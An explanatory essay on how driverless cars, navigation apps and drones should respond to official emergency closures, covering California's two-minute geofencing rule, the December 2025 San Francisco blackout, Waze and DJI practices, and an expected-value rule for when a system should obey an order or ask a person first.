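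The section doesn't require an emergency declaration either. It defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. House fires and gas leaks qualify, but parades and scheduled road repairs don't, because people know about them in advance.

The message need only identify a place (by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means), direct vehicles to leave or avoid it because of an emergency, and give an initial duration based on a "reasonable assessment" of the emergency. The official may extend the duration later. The section sets no upper limit on the size of the area or the length of the closure.

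Officials can send the message by any "commonly available" means of communication, such as a phone call. The section doesn't mention the Common Alerting Protocol or any other data format, so a dispatcher can read out an address and leave the company to mark the area on a map. This is convenient for an officer standing in the road, but it also means that officials have no central gateway like IPAWS for sending one message to everybody. They issue the message "to a manufacturer", so in a city with three robotaxi companies they have to send three messages.

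The company then has two minutes from receiving the message to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", not to empty the area. Much of the coverage confuses the two. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* says that the cars "must immediately exit the area". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, used similar language when it announced its new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which says that any vehicle already inside "must exit".

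The Alder County fire shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose the sheriff's dispatcher reaches a robotaxi company at 2:40 p.m. and the company directs its fleet at 2:42. A car 3 kilometres inside the zone gets out at 2:48 if it drives at 30 kilometres an hour, but at 3:18 if evacuation traffic slows it to 5. The company complies with the section in both cases, and would comply even if the car had a flat battery and never moved.

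The clock also doesn't start until the message arrives, so it leaves out the ten minutes a dispatcher might need to decide on an area and find the company's number. Another part of the section is meant to shorten that stage. Companies must keep an emergency phone line open whenever their cars are on the road, and a person who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. That person must be able to stop a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

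The section has no exception for people inside the zone who need a ride out. Once the company obeys the message, a robotaxi on its way to pick up a resident without a car has to turn back, unless the official draws the area differently or lets that car through. This hardly matters at a crash scene, where people can walk to the next corner, but in a wildfire evacuation it could matter more than anything else in the section.

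The statute bars the DMV from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements on phone lines, voice links and override controls, but it doesn't require the company to certify compliance with the geofencing duty. The DMV's testing rules partly fill that gap. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that applies for or renews a driverless testing permit must also certify that it will issue the geofencing direction within two minutes. This certification applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, although the statute's geofencing duty also covers driverless trucks. The DMV said in its announcement that a company could lose its permit or have it limited if its cars break the restriction, depending on the circumstances.

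### How the rule changed between draft and final text

The California DMV first proposed a stricter rule. Its draft *Express Terms*, opened for comment in April 2025, prohibited driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that had sent the message authorised travel to resume. The final version, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, returned to the statute's wording.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
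|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and no driverless vehicle may operate there | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
| When the restriction ends | When the agency that sent the message reopens the area | When the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it |
| If officials forget about it | The area stays closed to driverless cars | The area reopens, safe or not |
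| If a car can't get out | The company is arguably in breach | The company has complied if it gave the direction in time |

The public record doesn't show whether robotaxi companies forced this change. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes the new wording to "stakeholder comments" that the draft went beyond the statute, but doesn't say whose comments they were. The one objector that can be identified is San Francisco, the city that complains most about robotaxis. In June 2025, SFMTA (2025), again working with the city's police and fire departments, told the DMV that having to clear every message would burden dispatchers and first responders without making the cars work any better. The city preferred messages that expire automatically, which officials could extend when an emergency restricts a road for days. It added that a road can sometimes reopen before all the crews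 have left.

The city was probably right about incidents that last an hour or two. A dispatcher with six calls waiting will forget to reopen a street, and passengers will take detours around an empty block all evening. The draft was safer for wildfires. If Alder County's dispatcher sets a two-hour closure at 2:40 p.m. and nobody extends it, the company may send its cars back into the hills at 4:40, while the sheriff's evacuation order may stand for a week. The expiry field in a CAP message creates the same problem. The DMV could have kept both arrangements by letting closures lapse by default but keeping them in force "until reopened" in areas under an evacuation order.

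The industry's objections are easier to trace on other points. The earlier draft required a light or other indicator that responders could read from outside the car. SFMTA's December letter says the DMV "accepted industry arguments" and required only an indicator inside the cabin. Companies also opposed individual permits for remote assistants, the staff who advise a stuck car from a distance, and the DMV dropped those permits. These changes may affect a fire crew more than the geofencing wording does, since the crew has to walk up to a car and guess whether it will move.

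Neither the statute nor the geofencing clauses in the testing rules specify how a company should check that a message comes from a real official. When an official gives notice of wanting to send messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send them. The company could issue passwords or register phone numbers at that stage, but it isn't required to. IPAWS, by comparison, verifies the sender of every alert before passing it on. A company that gets a call from an unknown paramedic has two minutes to act, and the definition of an official is open-ended, so the company will be tempted to obey before checking, which could let forged messages through.

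### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic signals and in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing the following March, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually.

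SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. An analysis for the state legislature, Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, which looks like the same figure described differently. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's chief executive personally.

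Nobody sent a message under section 38751 that day because the section would not take effect for another six months. An instruction to avoid the dark part of the city could have kept out cars that were elsewhere, and that alone might have shortened the ambulance's wait. But an instruction to leave would have done little for cars that had already stopped, because many of them were waiting for help from a person at Waymo.

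According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Waymo has only about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is out. If all 1,593 stops had happened at once and each had needed three minutes of attention, 70 people would have taken about 68 minutes to handle them. The stops were spread over a longer period, and some cars surely recovered unaided. But Waymo itself blamed a surge in requests for remote help, which also slowed its answers on the emergency line. A dispatcher phoning in a geofencing message would have had to wait in the same queue.

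Waymo failed to move its cars during the blackout because it lacked the capacity, not because it refused. A company in that position can issue its direction within two minutes and comply with the law, yet still leave the street blocked. The blackout does support the case for speed, because a 30-second answer would greatly help someone who has been on hold for 53 minutes.

The Waymo case gives less support to the idea that officials see the whole scene. Officials saw the cars in front of them, but only Waymo could see its entire fleet. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

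### Fireworks in July and freeways in November

Section 38751 had been in force for three days when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's fireworks display over the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. Afterwards Waymos stood in long lines in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, and some got stuck in a roundabout. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reported that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. One driver spent two hours in the jam. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had contributed, and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre.

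Neither the company nor the mayor mentioned a geofencing message in their statements. The city may not have been able to send one. An agency that gave notice on 1 July could have waited until mid-August for the company's instructions, although nothing stopped the two sides from setting things up earlier.

A message would have worked best before the show ended, while the cars could still turn away. But the crowd was expected and wasn't yet an emergency under the statute. Once the jam had formed, an official could more plausibly have called it an emergency, but a car stuck in solid traffic can't leave, and one without power can't do anything. Keeping robotaxis out of the Presidio would also have left some of the crowd without a ride home. The city could agree on an exclusion zone weeks before such an event, but section 38751 doesn't let it impose one.

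The DMV can also impose much broader restrictions by ordering a permit holder directly, without a geofencing message. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the DMV ordered Waymo off all the state's freeways in November 2026. The company said the stoppage followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The DMV's rules define an imminent hazard as an operating condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can be completed.

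A geofencing message would not have suited the freeway problem. Roadworks are rarely sudden or unexpected, and the hazard came from how the cars behaved in them, so it wasn't confined to one place. The DMV's order also avoids several weaknesses of the two-minute rule. The company knows who the regulator is, it has time to confirm the order, and the order applies until the DMV changes its mind. But the DMV can't keep a robotaxi off a particular street while a house is burning.

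### What California will measure from 2028

Neither the DMV nor the companies appear to have published any figures on geofencing messages since July, so the public can't tell how many messages officials have sent, how quickly the fleets responded or how often an official closed a street unnecessarily. This is a serious gap in the case for obedience, because that case depends on both how quickly the fleets respond and how good the orders are.

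SFMTA anticipated part of the problem. In its December 2025 letter, it criticised the DMV for relying on companies to certify their own response times on the emergency phone line. It asked for monthly reports of how many calls the companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The DMV's proposed text did not require such reports.

Senator Cortese's bill, SB 1246, will require some of this data. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must report quarterly on how they respond to emergency events, obstructions and requests from officials, and the DMV must publish summary statistics. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 but doesn't take effect until July 2028, two years after the rule its data would help to evaluate. It also extends the definition of emergency response official to traffic and parking enforcement staff, so more people will be able to send a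 geofencing message.

Most of SB 1246 deals with capacity, the main weakness the blackout exposed. Companies will have to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars that may need help at once, and send technicians when a dispatcher asks. Until now, the law hasn't required companies to provide any help at the scene, according to Conklin (2026) in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities. Courts will be able to impose penalties, which IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts at up to $10,000 when a car obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes. Unlike the duty to issue a direction, a fine for blocking the road gives a company a reason to get the car out.

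An earlier version went further, requiring one remote worker for every five robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 600 people on duty, while Waymo has about 70. The committee's analysis cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can effectively supervise five to seven vehicles. But they studied constant monitoring, and remote assistants mostly wait for a car to request help. Legislators dropped the ratio after the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the companies' trade body, argued that they shouldn't write staffing ratios into law and should first see how the 30-second rule worked.

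The law also requires a company to tell local authorities where its cars are and what state they are in when a failure affects much of its fleet. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that, under the version of the bill the committee had before it in July, a fault in only a few cars could have triggered a notice and buried dispatchers in minor reports. Still, officials can draw a much better area if they know where 200 stalled cars are than if they have to guess.

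### Europe's rules for navigation companies

The European Union has approached the problem by regulating how traffic data is shared and used. Commission Delegated Regulation 2022/670, which has applied since January 2025, covers real-time traffic information, including the kind that navigation apps provide. Road authorities and others who hold certain traffic data in digital form, such as closures and temporary restrictions, must make it available through a national access point, a single place in each member state where companies can find it. The data must be in a standard machine-readable format such as DATEX II. Companies that use it must process updates in good time.

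These duties concern information. The regulation doesn't let a firefighter instruct Google to keep drivers out of a street, and it has no equivalent of California's two-minute deadline. But it addresses late or missing data, the failure that mattered most in the Skirball fire. Even there, it would have helped only partly, because it doesn't require authorities to collect data they don't already have. If an evacuation zone is outlined only on a paper map in a command post, the apps still won't receive it.

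California's rule works well even with the paper map, since an officer can phone and name the intersection. But the rule covers only driverless vehicles, so a person following Google Maps can still drive into the burning street, even though the officer's call will turn robotaxis away from it.

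## The case for warning people and leaving the choice to them

Navigation app companies mostly prefer to warn drivers about an evacuation order and still let them drive into the evacuation area. Waze asks its users to "exercise their best judgment when they are behind the wheel", and says that its evacuation feature "does not block any navigation".

A good argument for leaving the choice to drivers is that they may know things officials don't. A sheriff draws an evacuation zone from reports that may be twenty minutes old, while a driver at the junction can see which road has flames beside it. What the driver sees sometimes matters more than the official instruction, as it did for the people in Lahaina, Hawaii, who drove round a barricade in 2023 and escaped the fire. Other drivers have a reason to enter the zone that no official knows about, and an app can't tell them from sightseers. A parent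 may have a child at home alone, a carer may have a patient who can't walk, and a volunteer firefighter may be driving to the fire in a private car.

If the app refuses to give directions, the parent will probably drive home anyway, from memory and without the app's information about which roads are closed. A strict app may therefore withhold help from the people most determined to go, who are also the most likely to need it.

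The argument is stronger when more people heed warnings. Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading into a zone, and 50 of them have to fetch someone who can't get out alone. If a warning turns back 800 of the others, 150 needless trips go ahead along with the 50 necessary ones. A refusal that stopped all 200 would be better only if three needless trips did more harm than one necessary trip did good, which is hard to believe when a bedridden patient is waiting. But if the warning turns back only 200 of the others, 750 needless trips go ahead, or 15 for each necessary one, and those cars may block the road that the 50 need.

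### Waze's evacuation zones

If Waze receives an evacuation zone's outline in advance, its app shows drivers heading into the zone a pop-up that they must answer, and by default it routes drivers who are passing through around the zone. Firefighters get the same treatment as everyone else, so to take a faster road through the zone, they have to pick it from the list of alternatives.

If a county draws the zone only after the fire has started, the pop-up works, but the app may send drivers through the zone until its underlying map is updated. Wazeopedia's *Crisis Response Process and FAQs*, an older guide for Waze's volunteer map editors, explains that an outline affects navigation only after this update, called a "tile build".

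Those drivers may get no warning. Waze's more recent guidance, *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*, says that the alert appears only when the destination is inside the zone, and that driving through doesn't trigger it. (The older guide said that Waze also warned people who were already inside.) So Waze could send a driver crossing the Alder County hills through the fire by default, without showing anything about an evacuation. A driver who doesn't know about the risk hasn't chosen to take it.

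Waze's help page describes the advance zones as a pilot, available only in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, and not in California. All of the listed places plan for hurricanes, and officials can draw hurricane evacuation zones long before a storm. The recent guidance doesn't mention the default detour, so the pilot may have ended. Agencies now submit a web form instead of emailing, and are asked for a link to an official source so that Waze staff can confirm the order. Experienced volunteers can now request a separate "crisis alert" for hazards such as heavy smoke where nobody has ordered an evacuation.

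Although Waze believes in drivers' judgment, it still relies heavily on road closures, its strongest tool. Waze's overview of its crisis features says that closures "block" routes, while evacuation zones work through alerts. A driver can reject the detour around a zone but can't select a route along a road that Waze has marked as closed. Waze reported that it provided closures for about 5,000 road segments during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which affected 177,500 drives.

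### Google's crisis alerts

Google Maps, which has the same owner as Waze, does warn drivers when they select a route that enters an area affected by a wildfire, flood or other natural disaster, according to Google's help page. Tapping the alert brings up news and any available advice from local authorities.

For wildfires, however, the shape on the map is an estimate of where the fire is, and the evacuation zone may be quite different. Google bases its fire alerts on a machine-learning analysis of satellite images, and it cautions that the fire's real outline may differ from the mapped one by several miles. With errors that large, warning drivers makes more sense than blocking roads. If the map put a fire three miles too far east, blocking would close safe roads to the east and leave burning ones open to the west.

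| The driver's route | Waze, zone supplied in advance | Waze, zone drawn during the event | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside the area | Pop-up, which the driver must answer | The same pop-up | Alert, if Google shows a crisis there |
| Only passes through | Detour by default, with the faster road still available | No alert, and possibly a route through the zone | Alert, if Google shows a crisis there |

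### Why DJI stopped blocking flights

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, blocked flights in restricted zones for more than a decade before it switched to warnings. It introduced geofencing in 2013, using the drone's GPS position and a stored map of restricted zones, such as airports and prisons. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that a drone inside a zone would not take off, and one that reached the border slowed down and hovered. If a drone got in anyway, it landed itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways. From 2015, users with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves but had to apply to DJI to unlock others (Fortune, 2015).

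On 13 January 2025 DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where pilots see an alert but can fly on. DJI (2025) said this followed the regulators' principle that the operator bears final responsibility, and that it had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in the meantime.

DJI's other main reason was delay. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, can approve many flights near airports instantly through an automated system, but DJI still made pilots wait for an employee to review their requests. Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying over the White House* that the company tried to answer within an hour. Firefighters helping a neighbouring agency could lose "precious minutes or hours". In *Public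 Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, Colorado published a template letter for fire and police departments to send. When Hollister asked whether anyone had died because of a delay, DJI had no documented case, though its public safety director thought it was reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

These problems arose because DJI's block didn't accurately reflect the official rules. DJI drew its airport zones from an international template that didn't always match the FAA's boundaries, and its drones didn't recognise permission the FAA had already given. A drone that fully obeyed the FAA would have unlocked itself as soon as the agency gave approval. So the delays are as much a reason to connect the block to official permissions as to remove it.

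Welsh also compared the drones to a brand of car that refused to drive to certain places, and predicted that its customers would switch to another brand. This is probably why a single company finds it hard to keep a strict rule when its rivals have none. A law that applied to every manufacturer would remove the problem.

Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy team, disagreed with the change. He said geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI had pointed to Remote ID, a signal that works like a licence plate for drones, as a better way to enforce the rules. A columnist for Commercial UAV News replied that some of the technology has limits and that owners of older drones probably often ignore the requirement. A geofence can keep a drone on the ground, whereas Remote ID mostly helps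 the police find the pilot once the drone is in the air.

Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* notes that others suspected DJI of retaliation, because the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning its drones. DJI denied retaliating and said it had planned the change months earlier.

### The drone that hit a firefighting plane

A collision four days before the announcement made the timing look even worse. On 9 January 2025 Peter Akemann launched a DJI drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2.5 kilometres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that scoops up water from the sea or a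 lake. The crew landed safely, but the plane had a hole in its wing and was out of action for four days.

DJI's decision to remove the block can't have caused the collision, because the old system was still running. NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reported that Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the geofencing and it had failed. But Welsh told Hollister that DJI had placed only a self-unlocking zone over the fires, so pilots could override it. A drone also received temporary restrictions only if its owner had connected it to the internet.

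Welsh argued that a hard lock might have hampered the firefighters without stopping the sightseers. Fire crews who updated their drones would have received the lock, while a careless owner who never went online would not. This is a serious objection to any block that devices have to download, but it applies much less to navigation apps, which usually run on connected phones.

Accounts differ on whether the drone was in restricted airspace. Moore observed that the plane seemed to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions, in which case a perfect geofence would have made no difference. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, says the drone was violating a restriction. The Justice Department says only that restrictions near the fires were in force at the time.

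Remote ID might not have helped either, since drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast it and this one was apparently below the limit. DJI instead gave the FBI the buyer's email and shipping address. *Drone pilot pled guilty to crash involving tanker fighting Los Angeles wildfire* (Ding and Rodriguez) quotes an FBI official as saying that "the onus is on the pilot". A judge evidently agreed, and in September 2025 sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution (*LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, Courthouse News, 2025).

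Figures for the whole of 2025 are only suggestive. Avitt reports 218 drone sightings over American wildfires, compared with a total of 125 over seven earlier years. The Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles account for 184 of the 218, and both began before DJI's change. The other 34 are about twice the earlier average of 18 a year. Weaker geofencing could explain the increase, but so could more drones, more fires near towns or better detection.

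Since then the US government has moved towards flight restrictions that software can read. A June 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the FAA 180 days to publish temporary flight restrictions in an open format suited to drone geofencing. In May 2026 the agency proposed letting power plants, water treatment works and other critical sites apply for restrictions around them (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, 2026). DJI may have little part in these changes, because in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to a list of equipment it is not allowed to authorise, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service.

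### How much choice a warning leaves

Waze's default detour already determines which route many drivers take. In an online experiment reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people whether they would be organ donors. When donors had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in, and when they had to choose with no default, 79 percent agreed. The question was hypothetical, and nobody was in a hurry. A driver with a child at home will surely look for the faster road, but someone with no strong reason to enter the area will often accept the first route on the screen and may never open the list of alternatives.

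This supports the case for warnings, because a safe default can turn back most of the casual traffic while still letting the parent through. It also means that the company, or the agency that supplies the zone, decides where most people go. And when Waze receives a zone too late to change its routing, the same tendency to accept the default tends to keep drivers on the dangerous road.

The argument also depends on people trusting what they see when the directions are wrong. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a robot guide. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the participants had come in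 through a door marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just watched it make mistakes. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Some participants may have guessed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, so the result probably overstates the effect in a real fire. Earlier work supports the result, though. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended the wrong action, many of these students followed it, against both their training and the instruments.

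So drivers may not notice the danger when an app sends them towards a fire, even though they can see the road. Automatic obedience to officials has the same weakness, because drivers may follow an app just as readily when it passes on a mistaken order. In both cases it would help if the app gave its reason, such as "this road crosses an evacuation zone that the sheriff declared at 2:32", which drivers could compare with what they see ahead.

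People can also ignore a warning. According to the Justice Department, Mitchell Hughes flew a drone over baseball's All-Star Game in July 2025 even though his control panel had warned him about the flight restrictions. DroneXL (2025) reported that investigators found another pilot, who had photographed Cape Canaveral Space Force Base, had received several airspace warnings. These cases suggest that a warning has little effect on someone who has already decided to fly, but they can't show how often warnings fail, since pilots who heed them don't end up in court.

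### When nobody is driving

Akemann was legally in control of a drone that he could no longer see, so he knew less about the airspace around it than the firefighters did. An empty robotaxi has nobody at the scene. Its cameras may detect flames, and a remote assistant may look at the pictures. But then the company is making the choice, and its staff won't be in the fire. A passenger may be asleep or a child, and even one who sees the smoke can't steer around it.

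But a person's need to travel doesn't depend on who is driving. A resident of the Alder County hills who has no car still has to get out, even if the robotaxi has turned back because of a geofencing message. The argument for choice is stronger for this resident than for drivers, who can ignore the app and go. A fleet operator could let anyone inside the zone confirm a trip out, and ask officials before sending in an empty car to collect them. It would still need a default for passengers who don't answer, which should be to leave if the car is already inside the zone.

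Trips into the danger area are harder to justify than trips out. A parent without a car has as good a reason to fetch a child as a parent with one. But a private car stays outside the house, while a robotaxi may drop the parent off and leave for its next customer. A company that accepted such a trip would have to keep the car there until everyone was ready to go.

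## The case for automatic obedience under conditions

Software could obey some official signals at once and ask a person before acting on others. When the sheriff orders everyone out of the Alder County hills, a robotaxi company might immediately stop accepting trips into the zone, but have an employee review the case before a car abandons a resident who has booked a ride out. This middle position accounts for the fire departments' point that some orders can't wait and Waze's point that an order can be wrong for a particular person.

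The reasoning comes from older work on office software. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. An AI system that receives a fire alert has the same choice between acting, asking and doing nothing, though much more is at stake.

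### The usual conditions

Under the usual version of this position, a system may act on an order without asking only if it can identify the sender and the order covers a defined area and has an expiry time. The action must also be easy to undo, a person must be able to override it, and the system must keep a log.

Verifying the sender makes it more likely that the order is genuine, though how much more depends on how reliable the verification is. The order's area and expiry time limit the damage from a mistake. An order to avoid four blocks for an hour can do little harm if it is wrong, whereas a citywide emergency declaration with no end date could keep cars off thousands of safe streets. When the time runs out, the system should check whether the order still stands, since an evacuation order can remain in force after its CAP message expires.

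Some actions are much easier to undo than others. A routing app can drop a detour within seconds after officials cancel an alert. If an AI agent cancels a hospital appointment because of a flood alert, another patient may take the slot before the agent can rebook it.

An override is only useful if people can reach it, and San Francisco's dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo during the December 2025 blackout. Who holds the override also matters. A road closure that any passenger can dismiss is only a warning, but if only the sheriff can lift it, the system has no protection against the sheriff's mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to let passengers override an order to leave a building site, but not an order to stay off a burning street.

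The operator can use the log to undo the right change after a cancellation and to see how often the orders were correct, which nobody can work out from the cars' movements alone.

Horvitz adds a useful idea missing from the usual list, that a system should do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. In the same way, a fleet operator that can't tell whether an order covers a particular street could stop sending cars there without ordering out the cars already there.

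### When to act and when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that an order is genuine and right, *L* the harm that a system avoids by obeying a right order, and *H* the harm that it does by obeying a wrong one. If ignoring the order counts as zero, obeying it is worth, on average,

*pL* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

Obeying an order has a positive expected benefit when *p*, the probability that the order is right, is above *H*/(*L* + *H*), where *L* is the harm a right order prevents and *H* is the harm a wrong order causes. If the two harms are equal, the system should obey any order that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong order does only a tenth as much harm as a right one prevents, the system should obey any order with more than about a 9 percent chance of being right.

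The system can also ask somebody to confirm the order first. Suppose the person always gets the answer right, but the delay loses a fraction *k* of the benefit. Confirming is then worth *p*(1 − *k*)*L*, because wrong orders do no harm and right ones do less good. Obeying at once is better when

*pkL* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

The left side is the harm that delay causes when the order is right, and the right side is the harm that checking prevents when the order is wrong.

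Suppose an order has a 95% chance of being correct (*p* = 0.95), and obeying a wrong order does as much harm as obeying a correct one does good (*L* = *H* = 1). If confirming the order first loses a fifth of the benefit (*k* = 0.2), the delay reduces the expected benefit by 0.19 and the check prevents 0.05 of expected harm, so the system should obey at once. If confirming loses only a fiftieth (*k* = 0.02), the delay reduces the expected benefit by 0.019, so the system should confirm first. These numbers are illustrative. A real estimate of *p* would have to come from the error rates of real orders, and *L* and *H* are even harder to measure.

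Estimating *k* is easier. If the benefit shrinks evenly over time, a five-minute check reduces it by a fifth when people have 25 minutes to get out, and by a fiftieth when they have a little over four hours. With a day and a half before a hurricane, the same check reduces it by about a quarter of one percent. So the rule mostly favours obeying at once in a fast fire and checking first when a hurricane is still a day or more away, even if both orders come from the same office in the same format.

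Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest *p* at which a system should act without asking, *H*/(*H* + *kL*):

| Harm from obeying a wrong order | *k* = 0.02 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 1 (no time to ask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the benefit of a right one | 83% | 33% | 9% |
| Equal to it | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Ten times as large | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |

Horvitz's version works the same way, except that the probability is that the user wants the program's help. It has two thresholds because asking also bothers people. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, calls these options "Act, Ask, or Wait". A program doesn't need to calculate the thresholds during an emergency. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set them, although doing so implicitly puts a value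 on each outcome.

Assuming that the person confirming is always right favours asking for confirmation. Suppose that in the slow case, where *k* is 0.02, a tired duty officer also rejects one in ten correct orders. Confirming then loses almost 12 percent of the benefit, which is a loss of 0.11 for a saving of 0.05, so the system should obey at once after all. An officer who approves everything does not help either, because the check takes time and catches nothing.

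A system can also obey first and check afterwards. If the check catches a wrong order after a tenth of the harm is done, the right side of the inequality falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and acting at once is better even when *k* is 0.02. Ease of undoing is therefore probably the most important condition. For example, a company can turn its cars away from a street and spend the next five minutes finding out whether the order was real.

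The company should make that check once per order, not once per car. If Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants spent a minute on each of its 3,000 cars, the last car would wait 43 minutes. In a fast fire, that delay would eliminate the benefit of automatic obedience.

One objection is that the rule adds up harms to different people. An order might spare most drivers serious danger but strand one resident who can't walk, and the rule would still favour obeying it. Giving that resident a large weight in *H* helps only if the system knows they are there. A human override offers some protection, since the resident can tell somebody.

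### Where stopping is not the safe choice

Orders to "stop" or "keep out" are not always safe to obey. If they were, *H* would be close to zero for those orders, and a system could obey even a very doubtful one.

Automatic obedience works when the danger comes from the machine's own movement. A drone over an airport is safer once it lands, and a train is less likely to derail in an earthquake if it is going slowly. But a car leaving a wildfire is safer if it keeps moving. Stopped cars can also block everyone behind them, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout, and a mistaken order to avoid one of a town's two roads out would slow everyone's escape.

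Obeying a "keep out" order can also do harm when the order is correct, as when a robotaxi turns back instead of picking up a resident who has no car. The sheriff probably never meant to prevent that pick-up. So *p* has to be the chance that the order is right for a particular action. Under the same order, it can be 0.99 for refusing a sightseer and 0.3 for refusing a rescue.

Even a railway may need to do more than stop its trains. After an earthquake alert, BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, may have train operators hold their trains in place or drive them slowly to the nearest station. One of its engineering managers said the aim includes "moving the train to a safer location". Fleet operators could similarly tell cars to finish trips that leave the affected zone, accept no new trips into it, and stop only where they won't block the road.

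### Trains that brake for earthquakes

Earthquake early warning is the best working example of machines obeying a public alert without human approval. An earthquake sends out fast waves that rarely cause damage, followed by slower, damaging ones. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's location and size and send a warning that travels faster than the shaking. According to the US Geological Survey, people usually get several seconds of warning, and in favourable cases a minute or two.

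In BART's old earthquake system, described in Mass Transit's *BART Teams with UC Berkeley to Adopt Earthquake Early Warning System*, sensors along the track rang a bell in the control centre when the shaking there passed a threshold, and supervisors decided whether to radio the drivers. BART automated the braking about a year before it adopted early warning in 2012, but its own sensors could react only once the shaking had arrived. Connecting to Berkeley's experimental warning network let the trains brake sooner. BART was the first of the network's users to automate its response.

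A human check would leave a train less time to brake before an earthquake. BART's chief engineer said that a train going 72 miles an hour could slow to 32 in 20 seconds, according to Claims Journal's *BART Installs Quake Early-Warning System* (2012). Suppose the warning comes 20 seconds before the shaking and a supervisor spends 10 of them confirming it. The train is then still going 52 miles an hour when the shaking starts. Since a moving train's energy rises with the square of its speed, the delay loses about 40 percent of the reduction in energy, a *k* of 0.4. With only 10 seconds of warning, the check would leave no time to brake before the shaking. If braking for a false alert does a hundredth of the harm that braking in time prevents, then with a *k* of 0.4 BART should brake at once on any alert with more than about a 2.4 percent chance of being right.

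BART now uses ShakeAlert, the USGS earthquake warning system. BART's server estimates how strong the shaking will be and signals trains to slow down if the estimate exceeds level IV on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades shaking by its effects. If the earthquake turns out to be small, trains return to normal speed within five minutes. Otherwise, BART holds them for at least five minutes, and then drivers continue manually at about 27 miles an hour while staff inspect the track.

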